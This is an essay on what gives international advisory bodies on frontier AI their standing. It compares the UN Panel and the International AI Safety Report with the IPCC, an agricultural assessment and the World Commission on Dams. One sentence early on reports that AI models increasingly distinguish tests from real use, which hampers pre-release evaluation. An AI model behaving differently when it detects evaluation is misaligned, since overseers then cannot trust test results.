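# The legitimacy and standing of international advisory bodies on frontier AI

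## What gives an international advisory body standing

An international advisory body on frontier AI is a group of experts from different countries who assess the evidence about the most capable general-purpose AI models or recommend what to do about them. Its advice is not binding. Governments and the United Nations have set up several such bodies since 2023. Two prominent ones are the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, and the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a recurring assessment commissioned by the British government and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

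An international advisory body can compel almost nobody, so its influence depends on its *standing*, which is the degree to which a given audience treats its advice as something it must answer. A ministry that rejects a recommendation and publishes its reasons has granted the body standing even though it did not comply, unlike a ministry that files the report unread.

Governments want this kind of advice because most of their countries play little part in developing the technology. American companies produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, according to The Next Web (2026), and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes large-scale computing power as still concentrated in a small number of countries. AI's effects reach many more countries, but participation in rule-making has not yet spread as far. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 United Nations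 report, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 were party to none.

A government also cannot easily check the models by itself. Britain has its own testing institute, the AI Security Institute, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) still describes a real gap in capability between evaluator and evaluated. Testing before release has also become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Evidence of harm is scattered too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the UN Panel's observation that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

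### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

People may need advice and still not use it. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a Harvard working paper, named three conditions for its use. Later writers usually cite the version of these conditions in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003).

*Salience* is the relevance of information to a choice that somebody faces. It depends partly on timing, since even a correct answer has little salience if it arrives after the vote. *Credibility* is an audience's belief that the findings are technically sound. *Legitimacy* is its belief that the founders set the body up fairly, that it works fairly and that it is entitled to speak. All three are judgements, so governments can disagree about whether the same report is credible.

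Cash and colleagues argue that each condition has a threshold, and that a body that falls below any one of them is likely to fail however well it does on the other two. Their example for salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored because it addressed questions they did not care about. For legitimacy, they point to the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), when participants from developing countries began to object that too few of their scientists took part.

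On this account, most officials cannot check a claim about an AI model's abilities, so they judge credibility "by proxy", looking at who took part, which organisations stood behind the work, and whether interests seem to have steered it. The account also holds that people are more willing to find a source credible or legitimate when others already do. A refusal by one large country may therefore lose a body more than that country's own attention, because other audiences treat the refusal as evidence against the body.

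Cash and colleagues built their account from a literature review, workshops and case studies of water management, climate forecasting, crop research and fisheries. They say that thresholds exist but not where they lie, so whenever advice goes unused, one can always decide afterwards that some threshold was missed. This makes the three conditions much more useful for working out what might have gone wrong than for predicting it.

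### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists who study the European Union divide legitimacy differently. Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input* legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and governments' responsiveness to them, from *output* legitimacy, which comes from policies that work. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added *throughput* legitimacy, which depends on whether the people running the process between input and output account for what they do, work in the open, and let outsiders take part.

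According to the literature summarised in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019), wide participation and good results can each make up for a lack of the other. Good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, but bad procedure can discredit both.

This looks discouraging for an advisory body, which has no voters and makes no policy. Citizens have at best indirect input, because governments they may or may not have elected choose the experts, and years may pass before anyone can tell whether the body's warnings were right. In the meantime, procedure is most of what an audience can inspect. Schmidt and Wood similarly call throughput indispensable in multi-level government, because political input is remote and results are uncertain in the short term. The reliance on procedure would explain why so many quarrels over advisory bodies concern appointments, funding and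 drafts rather than findings.

### When governments edit the text

Strengthening one condition can weaken another, as in this invented case. Thirty scientists on a panel draft a summary that includes the sentence "Four of the six leading models broke into a simulated power-grid network without human help." Under the panel's rules, twelve governments may amend the summary before publication. The government of the country where the developers have their headquarters objects to the count, and the governments change the sentence to "Some models have shown relevant capabilities under test conditions." A government with no AI industry obtains a paragraph on access to computing power, and all twelve governments endorse the amended summary.

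The panel has gained legitimacy with the twelve governments, because all of them were heard, and some salience for the one that wanted the paragraph on computing power. It has lost credibility with any engineer who compares the draft with the final text, and salience for the people who run power grids, who needed the count that was removed. If the scientists had shut the governments out, the count would have stayed in, but the offended government could have said that foreigners wrote the report behind closed doors.

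Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in a workshop on AI risk saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI but expected it to face similar pressures. The paper describes insulating such a body from those pressures, without losing the legitimacy that comes from broad participation, as at least as much a political design problem as a technical one.

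Cash and colleagues also describe cases where the conflict can be avoided because one change helps on every count. Scientists from developing countries who join an assessment run from developed countries may bring missing knowledge, ask more useful questions and make the process fairer. Experts who help draft a text participate differently from governments that act on it once it is finished.

### Reporting lines

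A body's *reporting line* is the person or institution that commissions its work, receives it, and can change, approve or ignore it. Bodies that advise on frontier AI have five main kinds of reporting line.

Some advisory bodies answer to an assembly of states. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Assembly appoints the UN Panel, hears from its co-chairs up to twice a year and may later reconsider the Panel's terms of reference. The resolution does not give states a vote on the text of the Panel's reports. A broad vote gives an expert body about as much input legitimacy as it can get, but it also lets any state that dislikes the project vote against it publicly.

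A secretary-general can convene experts faster than member states can, because doing so requires no treaty or vote. The UN Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which produced *Governing AI for Humanity*, in this way. Its members could recommend new institutions, but only member states could create them.

World leaders gave the Safety Report a mandate at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, but the British government hosts it. The Crown owns the copyright, and Britain's AI Security Institute shares the *secretariat* (the staff who organise a body's work and often draft its texts) with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Bengio and colleagues state that the writers had full discretion over the content, but the report depends on its host for staff and continuity. British ministers created the Institute without legislation, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*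 counts two shifts in the Institute's mandate in 15 months.

A body may instead report to a regulator. The EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. The panel's advice has strong salience because an office with legal powers is waiting for it. The Commission also appoints the panel's experts and may dismiss them.

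Finally, a president or prime minister may name foreign experts to a national council. This is the shortest line of appointment, but such a council probably lasts only as long as the leader is interested in it.

### Who sits on the body

The founders of a body also have to decide who may choose its members, and governments can have a more or less direct role in this. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes how governments and organisations nominate IPCC authors and a bureau of experts selects them. For the UN Panel, the Secretary-General ran an open call, gave "due consideration" to states' nominations and recommended a list. More than 30 countries and international organisations directly nominated the members of the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, but those members gave only technical feedback.

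Limits on nationality give a panel more breadth but somewhat less expertise. The UN General Assembly allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, so the United States and China together can hold at most four of the 40 seats. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) reserves at least four-fifths of the places on the EU panel for nationals of the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area. With 60 experts, the panel can include at most twelve from elsewhere.

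Members' nationalities are a poor guide to who employs them. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members of the UN Panel whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. The limit on affiliation allows this if no company has more than two members. The EU rules are stricter and bar experts from working for an AI provider or holding a contract with one that could affect their independence. Companies review a draft of the Safety Report, but others write it. Each arrangement has a drawback. Experts inside the companies have unpublished knowledge, but an audience that judges a body by indirect signs will notice who pays them.

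Under nearly every founding text, members serve in a *personal capacity*, meaning they speak as individuals even if a government or employer put them forward. Guterres (2026), in *AI panel races against time*, told the UN Panel that its members were independent of any government, company or institution, including the UN. The rule leaves a government that rejects the body with no delegate to recall, but it does not protect a member's salary or research grant. The wording around the Safety Report is looser. Bengio and colleagues call the advisory panel members "representatives" nominated by countries.

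Disclosure of interests lets outsiders check a body's other claims to standing, but only if the disclosures are public. The European Commission must publish the declarations of the experts on its panel, which also cover relevant circumstances of close family. Candidates for the UN Panel must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and keep the information current, but the resolution does not require publication. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a shorter test of independence for a new oversight body: who can remove a member, and who pays them. By that test, the EU panel is independent of the AI companies but fairly dependent on the Commission.

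### What each audience protects

No set of rules will satisfy everybody, because governments, companies and civil society are each protecting something different.

Concern for sovereignty can make governments wary of an international advisory body. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," an American representative said of the UN Panel, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The panel can only advise, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about how much weight its advice will carry once other states start to cite it. Concern for sovereignty can also lead governments to seek closer ties to such a body. Oweke, a former negotiator on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some administrative link to the panel, while richer states opposed any channel for government influence.

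Companies risk giving up information and freedom to act. They hold most of the evidence about their own models, so a body that annoys them may have less to assess. Under EU rules, the AI Office weighs trade secrets before passing on the scientific panel's request for a company's information, and it can refuse the request. A company may well accept that a body is credible and still withhold data, because the body's next report could become the basis for a rule.

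Civil society groups mostly ask who is missing from these bodies. A UN press release on *Governing AI for Humanity*, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, warns that AI's effects "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". Adding more scientists would not address that concern. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political act even when scientists do it. If he is right, a panel could do faultless technical work and still lack legitimacy with the people whose priorities it left out.

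### Five questions for each case

A *boycott* is a refusal to take part in a body's work, including walking out midway. A *rejection* is a refusal to accept its authority or findings, whether or not the refuser took part. Neither shows by itself that the body lost anything, and beliefs about legitimacy are hard to observe from outside. The five questions asked about each case below therefore concern things that leave a record.

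One test is whether the body survived. This is a low bar, since a body can outlive its usefulness, but a refusal that ends a body clearly mattered. Another is whether it published on time, because delay directly reduces the salience of its work, especially in a field where a year-old assessment of what models can do may already be misleading.

If experts from the refusing country or firm stayed, the rule that they serve in a personal capacity held. The body kept their knowledge and also their names, which help with audiences that judge the body by its members. Access or money may still change even if the experts stay. A government can leave its scientists in place and stop paying, or a company can keep sending reviewers while withholding its test results. These changes may take a year or two to show in a report.

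The hardest question is whether there was uptake, meaning traceable use of the findings in a law, an official decision, a company's practice or a later institution. Praise in a minister's speech does not count, and even a citation may have been added to support a decision already made. The High-level Advisory Body achieved uptake on at least one point. It recommended a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly established one in August 2025.

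## Climate, agriculture and dams: earlier expert bodies that were boycotted or rejected

The bodies that advise on frontier AI are too young to show what effect a boycott or rejection has over ten or twenty years, but three older bodies in other fields give some idea. The United States, historically the largest contributor to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, stopped taking part in 2025. Biotechnology companies withdrew from an international assessment of agriculture shortly before its publication in 2008. Several large dam-building states rejected the guidelines that the World Commission on Dams published in 2000.

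### How governments and scientists produce a climate report

Governments control the IPCC, and scientists write its reports. It has 195 member countries, and hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess published research for it, according to the *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that covers UN environmental talks. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of limiting it. Each produces a long report and a short "summary for policymakers", and a synthesis report then combines the three. The member governments make decisions by consensus in plenary sessions, and they elect the bureau, the group of experts who lead this work.

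An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, at which experts draft an outline. Under the rules of the IPCC (2013), governments then decide whether to commission the report and set its scope, schedule and budget. This gives them a good deal of control over which questions the report covers before the assessment starts. A government that dislikes a topic will probably find it easier to keep the topic out of the outline than to remove it from a finished chapter.

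The bureau members in charge of the working group then choose the authors. They can draw on the names that governments and organisations put forward, and may add experts whom they know from their publications. The rules ask for a range of scientific views and regions, normally with at least two authors from developing countries. Governments can therefore influence the pool of authors, but a country's scientists can still be chosen if its government nominates nobody.

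IPCC lead authors write a first draft from the published literature and must set out competing views that have significant scientific support. Other experts review this draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then both review the revised draft for at least another eight weeks, and each government sends a single set of comments. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can check what a government asked for and whether it got it.

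Governments have the most power over the summary for policymakers. They comment on it in writing and then meet to approve it line by line. A delegate may object to a number, a verb or the order of two sentences, and the discussion continues until the delegates agree. The chapter authors attend to make sure that any new wording still matches the chapters. The work is slow, and for a synthesis report the rules allow five to seven working days to get through a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of 30 to 50.

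The chapters of a working group's report go through a lighter process, in which governments "accept" them as a whole. This means that governments consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced, and the cover must state that they have not approved the text in detail. Although the chapters mostly shape the summary, the authors may have to change an accepted chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list any such changes in writing.

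### What approval gains and what it costs

In a fact sheet, the IPCC (2024) describes approval as a dialogue between the people who will use a report and the people who write it. It says that governments' endorsement underpins the report's authority and that the line-by-line discussion makes the summary clearer. The IPCC can be expected to speak well of its own procedure, but its point about authority is hard to dispute, because negotiators from opposing countries can start from a text that all their governments have already accepted.

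*Politics of approval*, a study of how governments influence the IPCC's writing, traces their efforts from the election of the bureau through the outline, the nomination of authors and the reviews. The approval session is their last chance to limit or heighten the apparent significance of the findings. According to the study, governments often receive the final draft of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens, though they have seen earlier versions. A large ministry can give each section to a specialist, but a small country with two delegates cannot, so an equal right to object probably does not produce equal influence.

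Government approval also takes time. Oweke puts an IPCC assessment cycle at six to seven years and observes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The UN Panel on AI reports every year and doesn't need governments to approve its reports, so it avoids the delay but lacks their endorsement.

The need for consensus also gives a determined minority a great deal of power. When governments met in Bangkok in March 2026, they could not even approve the records of their three previous sessions. Germany and France complained that the records did not show who had said what. Saudi Arabia objected to counting the speakers on each side, saying that every member's view has equal weight, and India argued that the numbers did not matter in a body that works by consensus. India's argument follows from the rule, since a proposal backed by a large majority has no more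 formal force under consensus than one with ten supporters.

### The American withdrawal

The United States had attended every IPCC plenary since the organisation was founded in 1988. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), American officials did not get permission to travel to the March 2025 session in Hangzhou, China. Around the same time, NASA ended its contract for the support unit, a small staff that organises science and logistics for the working group on limiting climate change. NASA also abolished the post of chief scientist, held by Kate Calvin, who co-chairs that working group. The American government then nominated no authors for the current, seventh assessment and missed another plenary in Lima in October 2025.

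On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 organisations, including the IPCC (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The administration called them "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). This changed rather little for the IPCC. It is not a treaty, and it has no membership to resign because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. A country leaves by not taking part and not paying, and the United States was already doing both. A later administration could presumably return just as informally.

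American scientists have continued to work on the IPCC's seventh assessment. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at American institutions across its three main reports, all nominated through channels other than their government. The IPCC does not pay its authors, and their governments normally cover their travel. Philanthropic foundations have paid for some of the Americans' travel, and a group of universities and research institutions formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC to raise money for the rest. Gabi Hegerl, a climate scientist at the University of Edinburgh who has worked on several IPCC reports, nevertheless thinks that American scientists' contribution and influence have fallen for now. The author count cannot confirm this, because it does not cover how much time each author can give or who did not apply.

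The American government has given up its say over the wording of the summaries. If it stays away, other governments will approve the next ones without it. Some drafters may find this convenient, but American officials can later say, correctly, that their government never agreed to the text.

American funding is harder for the IPCC to replace than the American vote. The United States has supplied around 30% of voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, about $67 million, more than four times as much as the European Union, the next-largest direct contributor. The IPCC's budget figures show no American contribution for 2025. The first Trump administration also cut its payments in 2017, but other countries gave more, and the United States later resumed paying.

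Whether other countries will do the same again is uncertain. Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme, warned the Bangkok meeting that the IPCC's trust fund would run out before the end of the assessment if spending continued to exceed contributions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026). The IPCC's staff presented nine funding scenarios. Under the harshest, all meetings would move online and several activities would stop. But Jim Skea, the British scientist who chairs the IPCC, told Carbon Brief that only the worst combinations of low income and high spending would cause real difficulty during this cycle, and that other countries were again showing signs of stepping in. Sweden, for example, has promised to increase its contribution by 150%.

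Andersen described a shortfall that had lasted several years, so the American withdrawal worsened an existing problem. Cuts would affect experts from developing countries most, because the trust fund pays for them to take part, while scientists from richer countries are usually supported by their own governments. An American refusal to contribute could therefore reduce participation by scientists in Africa or South Asia and make the reports less legitimate in those regions.

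### A deadlock among the governments that stayed

The IPCC's most serious problem in 2026 has been that the governments still attending cannot agree on when to publish the three main reports of its seventh assessment. One group of countries wants all three published by the 2028 UN climate summit, COP33. That summit will conclude the next "global stocktake", a review of collective progress that countries that signed the Paris Agreement on climate change carry out every five years. The other group, which includes Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya, wants a longer schedule.

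The dispute over the timing of the IPCC's reports began at a session in Istanbul in January 2024, before the American withdrawal. Unnamed sources told the Hindustan Times that the United States had led the push there for a shorter timetable (*IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029*). If they were right, the withdrawal removed an influential supporter of the earlier date. Governments had already failed to agree at two meetings before the Americans first stayed away, so the withdrawal did not cause the deadlock. The Hangzhou session ran more than a day over time and only let work proceed without a deadline, as Dawn reported in *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*.

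By the time they met in Addis Ababa in October 2026, after nearly three years of argument, governments had narrowed the choice to four timetables. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, sets out all four. Each would deliver the report on physical science in April or May 2028, but they differ over the reports on impacts and on limiting climate change. The last of the three reports would appear in September 2028 under the fastest timetable and in July 2029 under the slowest, which leaves the two sides ten months apart.

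The case for a slower schedule is reasonable on its face. Governments must review three long reports and approve three summaries in quick succession, which is hardest for countries with few specialists. Under the IPCC's own rules, organisers are meant to avoid or at least minimise overlapping government reviews. Hindustan Times also reported a worry among developing countries in 2024 that a fast cycle would miss new research by their own scientists. By Bomzan's dates, the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even on the fastest schedule, only the physical science report would be finished before then.

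The other side says that late reports will be much less useful. The Dutch delegation told the Bangkok meeting that publication after the stocktake would "significantly lower" the reports' relevance to policy. There is also some reason to doubt that poorer countries want the slower schedule. The Least Developed Countries and the Alliance of Small Island States have both pushed for 2028, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). The chair of the Least Developed Countries group, which speaks for 44 of the world's poorest nations, signed a ministers' letter in October that accused those causing the delay of having "entrenched interests", as The New Indian Express' *UN climate panel fails to agree date for global warming update* reported. Motives are hard to establish from outside. Kenya has no obvious interest in protecting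 oil sales and may simply want the extra time.

The Addis Ababa session ended without a decision on the timetable or the 2027 budget, so the IPCC faced a halt to its work at the end of the year. At an online session, early on 4 December, governments agreed on the budget but put off the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on only "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Carbon Brief had also heard that the decision covers work only until the Singapore meeting.

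The scientists have kept working, although nobody can tell them when their reports will come out. About 650 people attended the first joint meeting of lead authors, in Paris in December 2025, and all three working groups had submitted preliminary drafts by the following March.

### The agricultural assessment and the companies that left

The World Bank and several UN agencies sponsored the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) to examine how agricultural research could reduce hunger and poverty without exhausting the land. About 400 experts contributed. Governments would approve the summaries at the end, as at the IPCC. IAASTD differed from the IPCC by also giving companies and campaign groups seats on its governing bureau, in the hope that people who had fought over farming for years might agree on the evidence.

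Monsanto, Syngenta and other biotechnology companies withdrew from the assessment in the last months before publication. They complained that the drafts overemphasized the possible risks of genetically modified crops and gave too little weight to the benefits, and that they had tried and failed to correct this. A defender of the assessment could answer that the authors had heard the companies and disagreed with them. An outsider would have had trouble deciding between these accounts, because the companies could have sincerely made the same complaints after losing a fair argument.

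Despite the companies' walkout, 58 governments approved the assessment's summary at a meeting in Johannesburg in April 2008. The United States, Canada and Australia entered reservations, giving the exercise some credit but declining to accept all of its conclusions. This was a milder form of rejection than the companies', and the procedure allowed a government to record its disagreement without preventing the others from approving the text.

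The assessment was meant to bring the opposing camps together, and once the seed companies left, its organizers could no longer claim that it had. Anyone who disliked its conclusions on biotechnology could now point to the companies' absence.

Campaigners for agroecology, which applies ecological principles to farming and relies less on purchased chemicals, cited the assessment as proof that an official international process supported them. Interest in agroecology also grew inside the UN, and the Food and Agriculture Organization held an international symposium on it in 2014. It is hard to say how much of that interest came from the assessment, because the movement was already growing and had other sources of support. Formal uptake was rather limited. It is difficult to name a law or lending rule that depends on the assessment, and its sponsors did not turn it into a recurring exercise like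 the IPCC's.

### The World Commission on Dams

By the mid-1990s, large dams had become so controversial that the World Bank found it hard to finance them without a public fight. In 1998, the Bank and the International Union for Conservation of Nature set up the World Commission on Dams. Its twelve members came from opposing camps. They included Medha Patkar, who had led the protests against dams on India's Narmada river, and Göran Lindahl, the chief executive of ABB, an engineering company that supplied equipment for dams. Kader Asmal, a South African minister, chaired the commission. The members served as individuals, and no government had to approve its report.

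All twelve members signed the final report, *Dams and Development*, in November 2000, though Patkar added a comment. Their views differed so widely that their agreement gave the report unusual weight. It found that dams had brought real benefits but had too often done unacceptable harm to displaced people and the environment. Beyond describing the evidence, it offered 26 guidelines for future projects, which called for, among other things, serious consideration of alternatives before choosing a dam and the consent of indigenous peoples whom a project would affect.

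India, China and other large dam-building states rejected the guidelines, objecting to the commission's authority as much as to the content. They regarded dam building as a matter of national development and saw a consent requirement as a possible veto over it. They also objected that they had not approved the guidelines and that no foreign commission could speak for them. The World Bank, which had helped create the commission, treated the guidelines as a reference for borrowers and would not make them a condition of its loans.

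The commission closed once it had reported, as its founders had planned, but its guidelines still affected dam projects in some countries whose governments had rejected them. Some banks and export credit agencies drew on the guidelines when deciding which dams to finance. In 2004 the European Union passed a directive that let companies in its carbon market use credits from projects abroad. A member state approving a hydroelectric project of more than 20 megawatts under the directive had to ensure that the project respected relevant international criteria, including those in the commission's report. A developer of such a project in India or China who wanted to sell credits in Europe therefore had to take account of guidelines that the national government had rejected.

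The directive counted as full uptake because it named the commission in law, but it applied only to projects that sought European credits. A state that paid for its own dams could ignore the guidelines. The hydropower industry later helped write its own sustainability protocol, which gave lenders and builders a standard they were more comfortable citing.

### Whether a boycott kills a report

None of the three refusals stopped the work. The agricultural assessment and the dams commission both published their reports, and the IPCC is still operating. These cases may make survival look more common than it is, because an assessment that collapsed before publishing anything would be unlikely to appear on a list like this one. Still, the claim that a report cannot survive without a particular company or country was wrong in all three.

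The dams commission best fits the rival claim that a boycott only changes who uses a report. Its guidelines were meant for the governments and companies that build dams, but the European Union and lenders made the clearest use of them. Similarly, the agricultural assessment's most loyal readers were people who already doubted the seed companies' approach. But the claim understates the loss, because in both cases the audience that turned away was the one whose behaviour most needed to change.

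Those two reports probably fared differently because of what their new users controlled. The European Union controlled entry to its carbon market and banks controlled loans, so both could press the commission's guidelines on people who did not want to follow them. Campaigners for agroecology had nothing comparable to withhold from Monsanto. A rejected report seems to keep its practical force when others who accept it can penalize those who ignore it.

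Keeping the experts was useful, but less so than one might hope. The 55 American authors preserve much of the knowledge that the IPCC could have lost through their government's absence. The dams commission kept every signatory to the end, including Lindahl, the head of a major engineering company, but the governments of dam-building countries still rejected its guidelines. Because Lindahl served in a personal capacity, he could sign a text that others in his industry disliked, but his signature committed nobody else.

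The IPCC's case complicates both claims, since governments that never left have been the biggest threat to its schedule. The American government withdrew its money, staff and say in decisions, but it could not withdraw the scientists, and it can no longer block decisions if it stays away from the meetings. Saudi Arabia and India still take part, and for nearly three years they and a few others have been able to withhold the consensus needed to set a publication date. Neither the agricultural assessment nor the dams commission faced this kind of delay, because the assessment recorded its dissenters' reservations and went ahead, and the commission never asked governments for approval.

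## The International AI Safety Report and the loss of American backing

The American government also declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, after backing the 2025 edition. The expert body that produces the report needed neither American money nor American consent. The report began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when 30 countries at the first AI Safety Summit agreed to support an independent assessment of the most advanced AI systems and their risks. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024, a full first edition in January 2025 and a second edition on 3 February 2026, in time for summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi.

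### How the writers produce it

When the UK government announced the report's rules in February 2024, it named the IPCC as one of the models but left out the IPCC's best-known step, government approval of the text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets the rules for the interim version and the first edition, gives the chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the exact wording. The chair and the independent writers also decided the content of the second edition.

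More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and the writers then sent a combined draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and the Expert Advisory Panel. They adopted the comments they thought appropriate. The report's publicity mentions over 100 experts, but this figure includes the advisers, so most of them did not write any of the report.

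Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley may nominate one member, and so may the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. For the first edition, Canada chose its chief science adviser, Brazil a computer scientist and Japan an executive at Sony. Under the 2024 rules, the panel should meet at least twice for each edition. If members disagree about a passage, the chair seeks consensus and then decides, and a member who still objects may have that view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. IISD says the panel shapes the report's scope, while Bengio and colleagues say it provides only technical feedback. Members can presumably persuade the chair to change the scope but cannot require it.

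Panel members' role also includes sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries after publication, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

The secretariat influences who writes the report and how it is edited. Under the 2024 rules, it handles the recruitment of writers, advises the chair on whom to choose, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila.

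### What each choice does for the report's standing

The report makes no policy recommendations, which allowed governments with very different policies to nominate experts for it. In January 2025, both China and the United States had a nominee. A minister can accept that AI models help attackers write malicious code without agreeing to regulate anybody. However, the report loses some salience because a minister who reads all 220 pages of the 2026 edition still has to work out what to do. Bengio seemed content to leave that to policymakers at the launch. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he argued that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

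Bengio can add to the text late because no government approves it. Writing of the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI shared early test results for its o3 model, which did much better than any earlier model on difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note about these results to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) before its publication in January. This would have been very difficult if 30 delegations had first had to agree on what the results meant.

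The same freedom has allowed the team to publish short updates between editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in October 2025. It reported that the software and reasoning tasks leading AI systems could complete half the time had grown within a year from those that would take a person 18 minutes to those that would take over two hours. An assessment that took six years to produce would have missed this change.

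But governments have promised nothing in return. The Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so a government that wants to leave has very little to renounce. By contrast, a government cannot easily disown an IPCC summary after approving it.

Because Britain provides the staff, the report doesn't need to seek contributions every year as the IPCC does, but it also looks British. Even Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, an article about American contributors, called the first edition a "U.K. government report". Britain has agreed with the other countries to provide the secretariat only until they settle on a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Britain has also moved the report from its own website to a separate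 one, but the 2026 edition still came from the same two institutions.

### The two editions compared

The lists of contributors in the two editions show what changed when the United States declined.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a nominee on the panel | 30 | 29 |
| Organisations with a nominee | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
| American government nominee | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce | None |
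| Contributing experts | 96 | Over 100 |
| American-owned AI developers among the reviewers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Microsoft | The same six and OpenAI |
| Chinese AI developers among the reviewers | Zhipu | None |

The United States is the only country that left the panel. This is easy to miss because the first edition gives separate counts for countries and organisations, while the second usually combines them. In *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". That is accurate for 29 countries and three organisations, but it sounds much like the first edition's total. Bengio and colleagues give the exact number of countries on Bengio's website.

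American backing for the first edition mostly reflected the Biden administration's choices. Britain published that edition on 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump took office, but the writers had finished their work under Biden. In July 2025 the British membership list still included an American nominee, Abby Warren, a senior lawyer at the Commerce Department. The update published in October also gave the number of countries as 30, so the United States probably dropped out late in the preparation of the second edition.

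### What Washington refused, and why

When the second edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to sign the final version, though it had given feedback on earlier ones. The 2024 rules do not ask governments to sign anything, so in practice the refusal seems to have meant keeping the country's name off the panel. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether American officials disliked the text or simply did not want to endorse an international report.

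There is considerable evidence of a general American retreat. The United States opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. No American officials spoke at an AI safety meeting alongside the UN General Assembly that month, although participants from the Canadian, Chinese and Singaporean safety institutes did (Axios, 2025). The withdrawal from 66 organisations followed in January. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, then told the Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Mint, *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*).

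After Delhi, the United States remained reluctant, even with close allies. France proposed that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The French digital minister told senators that Washington was not ready to join a statement with the other six countries, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative*, which relayed a Politico Europe story in November 2026. A White House official called the plan vague and worried about bureaucracy.

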